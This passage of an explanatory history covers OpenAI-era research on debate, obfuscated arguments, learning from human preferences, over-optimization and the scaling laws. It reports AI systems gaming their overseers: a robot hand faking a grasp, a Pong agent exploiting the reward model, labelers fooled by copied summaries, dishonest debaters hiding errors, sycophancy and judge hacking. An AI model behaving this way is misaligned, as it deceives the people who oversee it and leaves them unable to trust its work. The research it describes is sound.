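that is, if there is something she can say such that the judge accepts it whatever Bob replies. Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every" to the formula. If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the question, the formulas cover a class called PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve in a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues concluded that for any problem in PSPACE one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that perfect play gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines, because a standard theorem already says that PSPACE problems have this form.

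They illustrated it by counting primes, an example that also works with small numbers. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice says there are seven.

- She has to say how many lie in each half. She gives four for 1–8, which is right, so she must claim three for 9–16, where there are two.
- Bob challenges the upper half. She gives one for 9–12 and two for 13–16.
- Bob challenges 13–16. She gives one for 13–14 and one for 15–16.
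- Bob challenges 15–16, and Alice has to say which number is prime. She says 15. The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

If Alice miscounts the primes up to a million, Bob can challenge her to give a separate count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to her total, at least one of them must be wrong, and Bob challenges that one next. After about 20 challenges, they reach a single number. The judge has to check only the sums and whether that number is prime.

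The result assumes that both debaters play perfectly with unlimited computing power, and that the judge is a program that never makes a mistake and is chosen to suit the problem. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect real systems to reach all of PSPACE. They also found that the simple halving method cannot handle a debate in which Alice simulates something random, such as the weather, because she can choose the chance events so that each step looks plausible but the outcome is absurd.

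Amplification, like debate, reaches PSPACE, because the class can also be defined by splitting a question into subquestions to polynomial depth. In theory, the two methods can therefore supervise the same work. Debate can take fewer steps when a person would struggle to think of useful subquestions, because a trained opponent looks for them.

### Debating a handwritten digit

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, a small neural network, saw only the pixels they revealed, one at a time. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Neither could lie about a pixel, but both could choose which ones to show. The debaters were untrained search programs that used full access to the judge to look for the best next pixel.

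| | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, pixels chosen at random | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Debate, liar free to change the false answer | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| Debate, liar must commit to one false answer first | 85.2% | 88.9% |

A debate between an honest player and a liar helped the judge a lot, but in four-pixel games most of the gain came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit. When the liar could switch between wrong digits and the honest player went first, the honest player won only 51.0 percent of these games.

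Dishonest debaters won mostly by claiming that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The debaters could reveal only pixels with ink in them, so an honest debater could not show the evidence that would refute an 8, such as a blank spot where its loop should close.

This is decent evidence that debate can improve a weak judge when the judge can trust the evidence. We can't infer much from it about human judges, who have opinions before the debate begins and can misunderstand what they hear. OpenAI also built a website where one person could try to convince another that a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, while revealing only a single pixel. It invited the public to try the game in *AI safety via debate* (2018), its announcement of the method. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in the game, but they had played it only informally.

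### People in place of models

Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. In theory debate works if the judge is good enough, but nobody knew whether people were good enough judges. In 2018 language models could not hold a debate worth judging, so the researchers suggested experiments with people as the debaters too. In 2019 Irving and Amanda Askell, a philosopher at OpenAI, argued for such experiments at greater length and called for social scientists to help run them.

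OpenAI's "Reflection-Humans" team spent the second half of 2019 testing debate. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compared training a model that knows more than its judges to hiring a physicist and paying for answers that look good to a layperson, which would reward lazy and wrong answers. If a layperson could find rules that got honest answers out of the physicist, the same rules might work for training the model.

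The team took its questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). In each debate, two people who understood the answer argued before a judge who did not, one honestly and one dishonestly. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. It set the target that high because it was looking for rules that gave honesty a clear advantage, which a small statistical improvement would not have shown.

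Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a free-form debate were unreliable. The dishonest debater dodged questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the conversation away from the weak parts of the argument.

Barnes and colleagues responded by making the debaters break their arguments into short claims and argue about one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then used vague wording and decided later what they had meant. So the team added cross-examination, which let a debater question a copy of the opponent from the moment the opponent made a statement, with no knowledge of the debate since. With human debaters, a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could stand in for the copy. Anyone who had been vague on purpose would probably give inconsistent answers. In theory, cross-examination extends debate beyond PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, and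 the team thought it helped in practice.

### Obfuscated arguments

In late 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* that a dishonest debater can often build an argument containing an error neither side can find, and that they could not fix this problem.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. The honest debater says that it has smaller factors, and gives a standard test and a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims both that there are no prime factors below X and that there are none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which without solving a problem that is very hard for any ordinary computer. The dishonest debater can similarly say that the honest debater's proof must have a mistake in it somewhere.

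A judge might notice that factoring is hard and that checking a proof is easier, so Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would cause trouble by itself. But the same trick works more generally. To defend a false claim F, a debater can pick a statement A that has an even chance of being true, and assert both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, and nobody knows which. The debater then defends each of them in the same way. After ten rounds, the argument has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims, of which one is false. A judge who checks a claim at random has a 99.9 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, which is also what they would find in an honest argument of the same length.

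As far as the team could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they had studied. Honest arguments were long too, with two reaching about 30 claims each when less than half written out. The judge often needed to be at least 99 percent sure to side with the honest debater on a single claim. An expert who has seen hundreds of similar problems may sense that an approach is wrong, but that feeling is hard to turn into steps a layperson can check.

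The finding came from a small group who were also designing the rules. A reader asked whether other experts could find the hidden errors and was told that the team had not tested this systematically. But the logical construction does not depend on who is debating, and Irving and others had already pointed out that perfect play might require too much computation.

The PSPACE result had avoided this problem by giving the debaters unlimited computing power. If they have only polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano wrote, a judge can trust only conclusions in a smaller class, MA. This class contains roughly the claims whose whole proof a debater could write out and a judge could check with the help of some random choices. Debate may still help with arguments too long for a person to read unaided, but the theory no longer supports using it for arguments too long for the debaters to write out.

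Amplification has the same weakness. A person may split a question into parts that the model cannot answer, and the bad split can look just like a good one unless someone checks the whole tree of questions. Christiano accepted this. In a reply under *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, he wrote that he still considered amplification a plausible way to train very capable systems, but that the models' abilities seemed to limit the size of the tree. This was one of his reasons for moving on to "imitative generalization", which is meant to check what a model has learned from data as well as its step-by-step reasoning.

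### Larger models and newer protocols

Christiano also misjudged when models would be ready. In the discussion under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he wrote that he had expected debate and question-splitting to start "working interestingly" with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and that he "was off by about 2 orders of magnitude", meaning the models had to be roughly a hundred times larger. While he was at OpenAI, nobody had a language model good enough to test either method fairly, which helps explain why the early tests used pixels, puzzles and human participants.

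Theorists have since tried to recover some of what the 2020 result undermined. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops the assumption that the honest side has unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the debater arguing for the correct answer can always make the judge more likely to side with it than with its opponent, even within a fixed time limit. This helps if the model can write out its reasoning in a form people can check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why it often can't. A calculation that is short for the model may be too long to write out in steps a person can follow, so the debaters can explore only part of it, and the problem of hidden errors returns.

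According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, where Irving later became chief scientist, a dishonest debater can use a strategy that takes little computation but forces the honest debater to solve a much harder problem. Prover-estimator debate, which appeared in June 2025, is meant to correct this imbalance. One debater, the prover, splits a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each part and does not have to find the error. To win, the prover has to show that one of the estimates is too high or too low. If neither debater can predict better than chance whether a part is true, the estimator can say 50 percent, and a dishonest prover cannot show that this estimate is wrong.

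The guarantee holds only for claims that have a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion does not change when the estimates are slightly off. A true claim without such an argument can still lose the debate. Nobody has shown how many of the questions people care about have stable arguments, and researchers disagree about how much the new protocol helps in practice.

In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues measured oversight directly in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*. They had weaker models oversee stronger ones in four games and rated both sides as chess players are rated. When the stronger side was 400 points ahead, a gap at which the stronger chess player would expect to score about ten points out of eleven, oversight succeeded about 52 percent of the time in debate and less than 14 percent in the other three games. Even debate failed too often at that gap to be relied on as the only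 safeguard.

The idea has also outlasted the team that proposed it. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman of Anthropic wrote that his group's main agenda for this problem was debate between AI systems with a human moderator, and he traced the idea to the 2018 paper. Julian Michael, in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, added that judges should know how confident to be so that they can avoid serious mistakes, a goal the early work had stressed less. In July 2026, a research update titled "RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking" reported that training models through debate made their answers more accurate but also led to ways of exploiting the judge.

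## Experiments on learning from human judgments

Christiano and Irving designed amplification and debate for tasks that people cannot judge unaided. Most of the experiments that OpenAI and DeepMind ran in the same years used tasks that people can judge, such as playing video games, controlling simulated robots and writing short summaries. The researchers wanted to know whether an agent could learn a goal from a practical number of human judgments, and what would happen if training optimized the agent too strongly for that goal.

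### The boat race

In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described a boat that circled in a lagoon, where it could hit three targets for points on each lap, instead of finishing its race. The game, CoastRunners, was one of several racing games OpenAI used to compare learning algorithms, and the researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

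DeepMind (2020) classified the points CoastRunners gave for hitting targets as a shaping reward, an intermediate reward that makes a distant goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which behavior is best. They don't if the agent gains points for reaching a better position and loses the same number for going back, because a full circle then earns nothing. In CoastRunners, the boat lost no points for going back, so it could circle and score on every lap.

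Anyone watching the boat could see that something was wrong, but few people could have written a correct reward in advance. Amodei and Clark therefore suggested training agents on human demonstrations or on human judgments of the agents' performance. They thought a very small amount of feedback might have stopped the circling. They did not try this on the boat, but six months later Amodei and colleagues at both labs published a test of the idea on other games.

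### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents that never saw the score of the game they were playing. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The agent acted, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more reward from a reward model, a network that predicts which behavior people prefer.
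2. A person watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one, called them equal, or said they could not compare them.
3. A training procedure adjusted the reward model to fit all the answers so far.

The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it hard to give consistent scores. To turn comparisons into a reward, they assumed that a person is more likely to choose a clip the higher its total reward. If R(A) is the sum of the rewards that the model assigns to each step of clip A, then the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

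P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

Suppose the model assigns rewards of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 to the three steps of clip A, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to the three steps of clip B. The totals are 2 and 1, so the model predicts that a person will choose A with probability exp 2 / (exp 2 + exp 1), which is about 7.39 / 10.11, or 73 percent. Training minimizes the negative log of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so a surprising answer changes the model more. After many comparisons, the model gives high rewards to whatever tends to appear in the clips that people choose.

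Chess federations use the same kind of rule to turn a gap between two players' ratings into a chance of winning. Only the gap matters, so totals of 102 and 101 would also give 73 percent. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that people respond at random 10 percent of the time, which lowers the prediction in the example to about 71 percent. They trained three reward models on different samples of the answers and mainly asked people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. On some tasks, this worked worse than picking pairs at random.

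| Task | Human input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated-robot tasks | 700 comparisons per task | Close to training on the true reward |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 comparisons per game | Mixed; better than the true reward on Enduro, stuck on the first level of Qbert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 comparisons, under an hour | Repeated backflips, landing upright |
| A simulated robot moving on one leg | 800 comparisons, under an hour | Learned |
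| Driving level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 comparisons | Learned, though changes of background confused the agent |

The researchers knew the true reward for the eight robot tasks and seven games in the table, so they could grade the agents afterward and compare people with a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, a person's answer was between half as useful and just as useful as the program's. People sometimes did better than the program. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent acting at random hardly ever passes another car, so it can learn little from the score, but the human judges rewarded it for getting close.

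Each result with human judges came from a single run, and a member of the research team gave the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The backflip and the other new behaviors had no true reward to score them against, so the evidence for them is videos of agents that the researchers trained with their own feedback. A backflip is easy to recognize on video, however. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and that the resulting flips were less elegant.

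Christiano writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training on expensive human judgments was impractical. The 2017 experiments were good evidence against this view, since people judged less than 1 percent of what the agents did. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $25 for computing and $36 for 5,000 judgments at the US minimum wage, so cutting the number of judgments much further would have saved little.

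### Two ways to fool the judges

The 2017 work also produced new cases of reward hacking. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the results, showed an agent playing the video game Pong that hit the ball back and forth without trying to win the point. This happened when people stopped giving feedback early in training. The reward model had learned from clips of the agent's early, unskilled play, and as the agent improved, it reached situations that nobody had judged. The model overestimated the reward in some of these situations, and the agent learned to seek them out. People therefore had to keep giving feedback as the agent changed.

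OpenAI reported that a simulated robot hand, which was supposed to grasp an object, moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The human judges mistook this for a real grasp, so the reward model learned to reward it. More feedback of the same kind would not have fixed the problem. The researchers instead added thick white lines to the picture so that people could judge depth.

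In Pong, the reward model didn't match people's judgments. With the robot hand, the people judging were wrong about what had happened. Later experiments at OpenAI made a lot of progress on the first problem and much less on the second.

The two labs continued to collaborate for another year. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) combined human comparisons of clips with demonstrations by expert players on nine Atari games. OpenAI then moved its experiments to language tasks.

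### From games to GPT-2

Christiano had wanted to apply the 2017 work to language sooner. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a main developer of OpenAI's first GPT model, helped him build a prototype with an LSTM, an older kind of network for text, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Christiano still planned to finish a language version in the first half of 2018 and a first version of amplification around the end of that year. He writes in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that both schedules were about 2.5 times too optimistic. Irving was even more convinced than Christiano that language was the most important area to study. In 2018 he started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because colleagues were developing GPT-2 at the same time.

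The team published its first results in September 2019 in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights and trained it on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage from a novel, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers hired through Scale AI chose the best of four texts for each prompt. Reading the prompt took most of their time, so they were given several answers to judge once they had read it. The formula for two clips extends to four texts by adding two more terms to the denominator.

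A game limits what an agent can do, but a language model can write any string of words, including strings that no labeler has ever seen and the reward model wrongly scores highly. The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes y, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the original model would have written it, and β sets the size of the penalty. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely and β = 0.1, the answer loses about 0.3 points, because log 20 is about 3. The average of log(π/ρ) over the model's own answers is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. In a trial without the penalty, a model rewarded for positive sentiment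 wrote "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

In the style tasks, labelers preferred the text of a model trained with 5,000 labels to the original model's text 88 percent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 percent for description. More labels hardly helped. The summarization task used 60,000 labels and produced a stranger result.

| | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences copied whole from the source | 71% | 98% |
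| How often labelers preferred the model's summary to one a person had written | 96% | 84% |
| How often labelers preferred it to the first three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |
| Accurate summaries, by the researchers' own check of 30 | 26 | 29 |

Ziegler and colleagues said the model had become a "smart copier". When summarizing Reddit posts, it copied the opening words 28 percent of the time, but almost never when the post began with "hi" or "hello". Copying kept its summaries accurate. A model trained on human-written summaries paraphrased instead, and only 8 of its 30 Reddit summaries were accurate.

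Labelers preferred the model's copied summaries to good ones written by people, though the researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and captured the point better. This may be because the researchers had told labelers to mark down inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and a labeler in a hurry can quickly check whether a sentence comes from the source. The researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time on which of four texts was best, and with the labelers less than half the time. As with the robot hand, the model had learned to satisfy its judges, and by the labelers' preferences alone it would have counted as much better than a human writer.

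The team kept collecting labels while the model trained because of what had happened in Pong. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) says that labels typically had to come back within about 30 minutes, so the researchers often discovered a drop in label quality only after a training run had ended.

In one run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so training favored the text labelers would dislike most. The error also affected the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the model close to ordinary English instead of the gibberish a reversed reward would usually produce. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and found out when it had finished. They suggested giving labelers a way to stop training, like the cord Toyota's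 factory workers can pull to stop the production line.

### Better labels and larger models

Irving left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over what became the Reflection team. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to the Reddit posts and changed how they worked with labelers. They sent labelers comparisons in large batches instead of during training, gave them detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. Labelers now agreed with researchers on which of two summaries was better 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73 percent).

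The team used models built like GPT-3, with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion weights, and collected about 65,000 comparisons. For each post, labelers compared the model's summary with the poster's own.

- They preferred the summaries of the 1.3-billion-weight model trained on feedback 61 percent of the time. A model ten times its size, trained only to imitate human summaries, managed 43 percent.
- The 6.7-billion-weight model did better still. It tended to write longer summaries, which labelers liked, but after correcting for length they still preferred it about 65 percent of the time.
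- Labelers gave the larger model's summaries a perfect score 45 percent of the time, and the human ones 23 percent.

One post came from a nervous 20-year-old who was about to cycle to the beach for his first date. The model trained to imitate people wrote a summary saying he was going on a date with a girl he had met a few days earlier. The summary from the model trained on feedback included that it was his first date, it was the next day, they were cycling and he was nervous. Both summaries ended with his question about what to bring and do.

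The models could also summarize news articles, though they were trained only on Reddit. The larger one did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, and its summaries were about half as long. The difference in length makes a direct comparison difficult, but the model had clearly learned something about good summaries that applied beyond Reddit.

It is less certain how much of the improvement came from the method. The labels took thousands of hours, and the researchers could not afford to pay people to write an equal amount of high-quality summaries for a model to imitate. The experiment therefore shows that training on careful human feedback works better than imitating what Reddit users wrote, but not that it works better than imitating careful human writing. Training the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on a single GPU. This cost far more than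 the $25 of computing for an Atari game, but *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* describes the result as seemingly ready for production. Some of the team began applying the method to OpenAI's products, which led to InstructGPT.

### Over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues also measured what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for a high score. They trained a series of models against an early version of their reward model, with progressively smaller KL penalties that allowed stronger optimization, and asked labelers to judge the summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. As optimization grew stronger, the reward model predicted further improvement, but labelers liked the summaries less, until the predicted scores and the labelers' judgments were negatively correlated. Researchers call this over-optimization, and it is the same problem that appeared in Pong.

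The same thing happened with ROUGE, an older automatic score that counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. Quality peaked earlier and lower than with the learned reward, so learning the reward from people only reduced the problem.

Each point on such a curve requires new human judgments, so the effect is expensive to study. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then train a language model against a smaller reward model and check its gold score as often as they liked.

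They also used a simpler method than reinforcement learning, called best-of-n: take n answers from the original model and keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score rises to 1 at d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. It is back to zero at d = 4 and negative beyond that. For reinforcement learning the formula is R = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, which is better support than a curve fitted afterward.

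Some over-optimization comes from random error in the scores. If a reward model's score is the true value plus independent random noise, the answer with the highest score will tend to be one whose score was raised by noise. When the true values and the noise both follow a bell curve and vary equally, half of any apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions the true score would keep rising slowly, but in the experiments it fell. The reward models must therefore have had other errors, such as rewarding features that go with good answers in ordinary text but stop doing so at the extremes.

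More labels and larger reward models delayed the fall in the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. The KL penalty, which the 2019 and 2020 work had relied on, acted much like stopping the training early and did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the original model. Gao and colleagues warned that this result could depend on their settings. Their gold model was a stand-in for people, so the experiment could not detect mistakes that people make.

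### How companies train on preferences now

In 2026 companies and researchers still use much the same procedure. According to *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the standard approach is to train a reward model on pairs of answers and then optimize the language model, though often with newer algorithms than OpenAI used in 2020. One popular variant, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model. Another, Constitutional AI, replaces many human comparisons with a model's own criticism of its answers, based on written principles. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), which calls RLHF "fiddly", describes both variants.

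Over-optimization is still a problem. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) lists several remedies, including the use of several reward models at once, which the 2017 experiments had already tried in a simple form. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far one can safely push with a given amount of data. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-weight model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons. If M is the number of comparisons and K the KL divergence that the trainers allow, the best achievable improvement grows roughly as

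√min(log M, K).

More data will not help much when K is smaller than log M. When log M is smaller, further training gains little and risks over-optimization, so K should grow only as fast as log M. Because the ceiling depends on the logarithm of M, raising it takes much more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling by a factor of √2, or about 41 percent.

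### Work that people judge badly

These formulas describe the gap between a reward model and its judge, so they do not help when the judge is wrong. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) separated problems that better engineering could solve within RLHF from problems that need another method. They put many kinds of human error in the first group, including errors caused by haste, boredom or a bad camera angle. They put two human limitations in the second: people cannot evaluate difficult work well, even with plenty of time, and others can mislead them.

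One common result of learning from human judgments is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what the user seems to believe. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain how it can grow during training. If the people comparing answers are biased toward those that agree with the user, the reward model can learn to score agreement higher on average. Training then makes agreement more common than it was in the original model, even where the user is mistaken. In computational experiments, they often found that agreement received a higher reward, and this difference changed the model's behavior in every configuration they considered. They propose subtracting a small penalty for agreement from the reward, but this kind of correction requires knowing about the bias in advance.

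The OpenAI team knew that its experiments did not address this problem. Ziegler and colleagues gave amplification and debate as reasons for moving to language, because both methods need models that can discuss things with people. But no model helped a person judge anything in the 2017, 2019 and 2020 papers. Ngo argues in *What just happened?* that the engineering became detached from the theory right away. That seems a fair description of the published experiments but less fair of the plan, since the theory required a working way to train on human judgments, and in 2017 nobody had one for language. After the 2020 paper, the team began to study tasks in which people need a model's help, starting with summarizing whole books.

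Stiennon and colleagues considered summarization a safe task to start with. They wrote that an inaccurate summary of a news article is easy to notice because a person only has to read the article. Two years later, Saunders and colleagues gave people unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries. Casper and colleagues report that the participants missed more than half of the critical errors.

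## Why safety researchers at OpenAI trained larger language models

Several people who worked on OpenAI's human-feedback experiments also helped build its language models. Tom Brown, a coauthor of the 2017 paper on learning from people's choices between video clips, was first author of the GPT-3 paper. Daniel Ziegler and Jeffrey Wu worked on both GPT-3 and the 2019 and 2020 feedback experiments with text. Dario Amodei worked on all of these projects. He and Geoffrey Irving, at least, thought that safety research needed larger models.

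### The argument for strong models

Amodei told the journalist Karen Hao in 2019 that he wanted a language model that people could give feedback on and that was "strong enough that we can really have a meaningful conversation about human values" (from Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*, quoted in Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*). People can show an agent that plays Pong which clip they prefer, but they cannot ask it when it is acceptable to break a promise. Amplification and debate also require a model that can use language.

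Amodei also wanted to study failures before they became dangerous. He told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would arrive, so OpenAI looked for systems that fell short of AGI but shared some of its difficulties. He hoped that if researchers could handle those, they would be more or less "ready for the bigger leagues". Researchers cannot learn much about how a model might mislead its judges by studying one that can barely write a coherent sentence.

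Irving reached a similar conclusion from practical experience. He recalls in Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) that the team struggled for a while to get language models to obey instructions and then thought, "OK, let's just make the language models stronger."

Hao's quotation was published years later but dates from the time, whereas Irving was looking back. The 2019 paper on training GPT-2 with human feedback explains why safety researchers wanted a language model, but not why they needed one as large as OpenAI could build.

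Another reason Amodei wanted the largest possible model was that a company with a lead over its competitors could use the extra time to make its models safe. Hao reports that Amodei urged OpenAI to scale up as fast as it could without releasing the results immediately. Ngo's understanding is that Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

A lead is useful for safety only if somebody else would have built the same thing soon afterward. Hao doubts that anyone would have, arguing that only OpenAI, with its billionaire backers and Sam Altman's talent for raising money, would have spent so much on language models. Ngo thinks she underestimates how quickly computing was getting cheaper, which would have made such models affordable for other companies.

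### GPT-2 and its staged release

Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever did most of the work on the first GPT model, from 2018. According to Ngo, Amodei then pushed to scale it up. The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce misleading news stories and other deceptive text. It released larger versions over the following months and the full model in November.

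The staged release, an early trial of building quickly and publishing slowly, delayed the full model by about nine months. But OpenAI could not keep everything it knew inside the company. Mallaby writes that when Irving moved to DeepMind, he knew OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. Irving could not say so openly, but he urged his new colleagues to work harder on language.

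### The scaling laws

By then the group around Amodei had found a way to predict how much a larger model would improve. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) measured how a model's errors shrink with more weights, text or computation. Jared Kaplan of Johns Hopkins University and Sam McCandlish of OpenAI led the research, and Amodei, Brown and Wu were among their coauthors.

They measured error by the cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the word that actually came next, its loss on that word is −log p, and the researchers averaged this over a large amount of text. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models* (2024) gives the formula that Kaplan and his coauthors used as

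L(X) = (X₀ / X)^α.

Here X is the number of weights, the amount of text or the amount of computation, and X₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to the measurements. This kind of relationship is called a power law. Multiplying X by ten always multiplies the loss by the same factor, 10^(−α).

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.08 and that a model typically gives the right word a 1-in-20 chance. Its loss is log 20, or about 3.0. A model with ten times as many weights has 0.83 times the loss, about 2.5, which corresponds to a 1-in-12 chance. Another tenfold increase brings the loss to about 2.1 and the chance to 1 in 8. Each tenfold increase costs far more than the last, but a company can estimate the improvement before paying for it.

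Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth and width hardly mattered within wide limits. Larger models also learned more from the same amount of text. Kaplan and colleagues therefore concluded that the best way to use a fixed amount of computing power was to train a very large model on a fairly modest amount of text and stop well before it had finished improving.

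In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues revised the advice on how to divide the compute budget. Many researchers now also add a constant to the loss formula to represent the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), nobody has settled why the loss follows a power law.

The formula was also incomplete for safety researchers because it predicted how well a larger model would guess the next word, but not what else the model could do or how it would fail.

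### Who wanted to publish

The scaling-laws paper showed every other laboratory that larger models would perform better. In *What just happened?*, published in August 2026, Ngo praised outsiders who had kept quiet about ideas that might speed up AI, and contrasted them with Amodei, whom he described as unwilling to hold back even the scaling laws. He later withdrew this criticism of Amodei.

The comments under the essay contain the evidence that changed his mind. One commenter wrote that the paper had been withheld for about six months. Another reported hearing some years earlier, from "a well-placed source", that Amodei had opposed publishing it. Ngo replied that he had no inside information and had inferred Amodei's attitude from Amodei's position as team leader and senior author. He still found it odd that a paper could come out against its team leader's wishes, and suspected that the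 source was too charitable to Amodei.

A six-month delay would put the results in mid-2019, which is consistent with Anthropic's later statement that its future founders developed the scaling laws that year. The report that Amodei objected is anonymous and second-hand. It is a good reason for Ngo to drop his inference but does not establish what Amodei wanted.

### GPT-3

Anthropic has also written that the scaling laws were part of the justification for training GPT-3. Ngo says that Amodei led the effort to train it on 10,000 V100s, then among the most powerful chips available for training models. Hao reports that some researchers at OpenAI would have preferred to scale up more gradually because they thought this would be more scientific and predictable.

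*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, describes a model with 175 billion weights. That was more than 100 times as many as GPT-2 had, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). GPT-3 could often do a new task from an instruction or a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. GPT-2 mostly could not do this. Average accuracy across 42 tests rose with model size, and the increase was steeper when the prompt included examples.

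This came much closer to the system Amodei had described to Hao, one that people could talk to. It also came closer to the danger OpenAI had described in 2019, since people had trouble telling GPT-3's news articles from those written by humans.

By the end of 2020, OpenAI was giving safety reasons for selling strong models as well as for building them. It did not publish GPT-3's weights, but soon after the GPT-3 paper appeared in May 2020, it began selling access to its models through an online interface, its first commercial product. In a December announcement, OpenAI (2020) quoted Mira Murati, a senior vice president, as saying that products gave the company experience with safe deployment. She added that the company was beginning to understand how to make such models safer and align them with human preferences.

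The same announcement describes a slightly smaller role for Amodei than his website does. On his website, he says he led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3, while the announcement credits him with "collaborating with the team" to build them and with setting the direction of research together with Sutskever.

### Whether Christiano agreed

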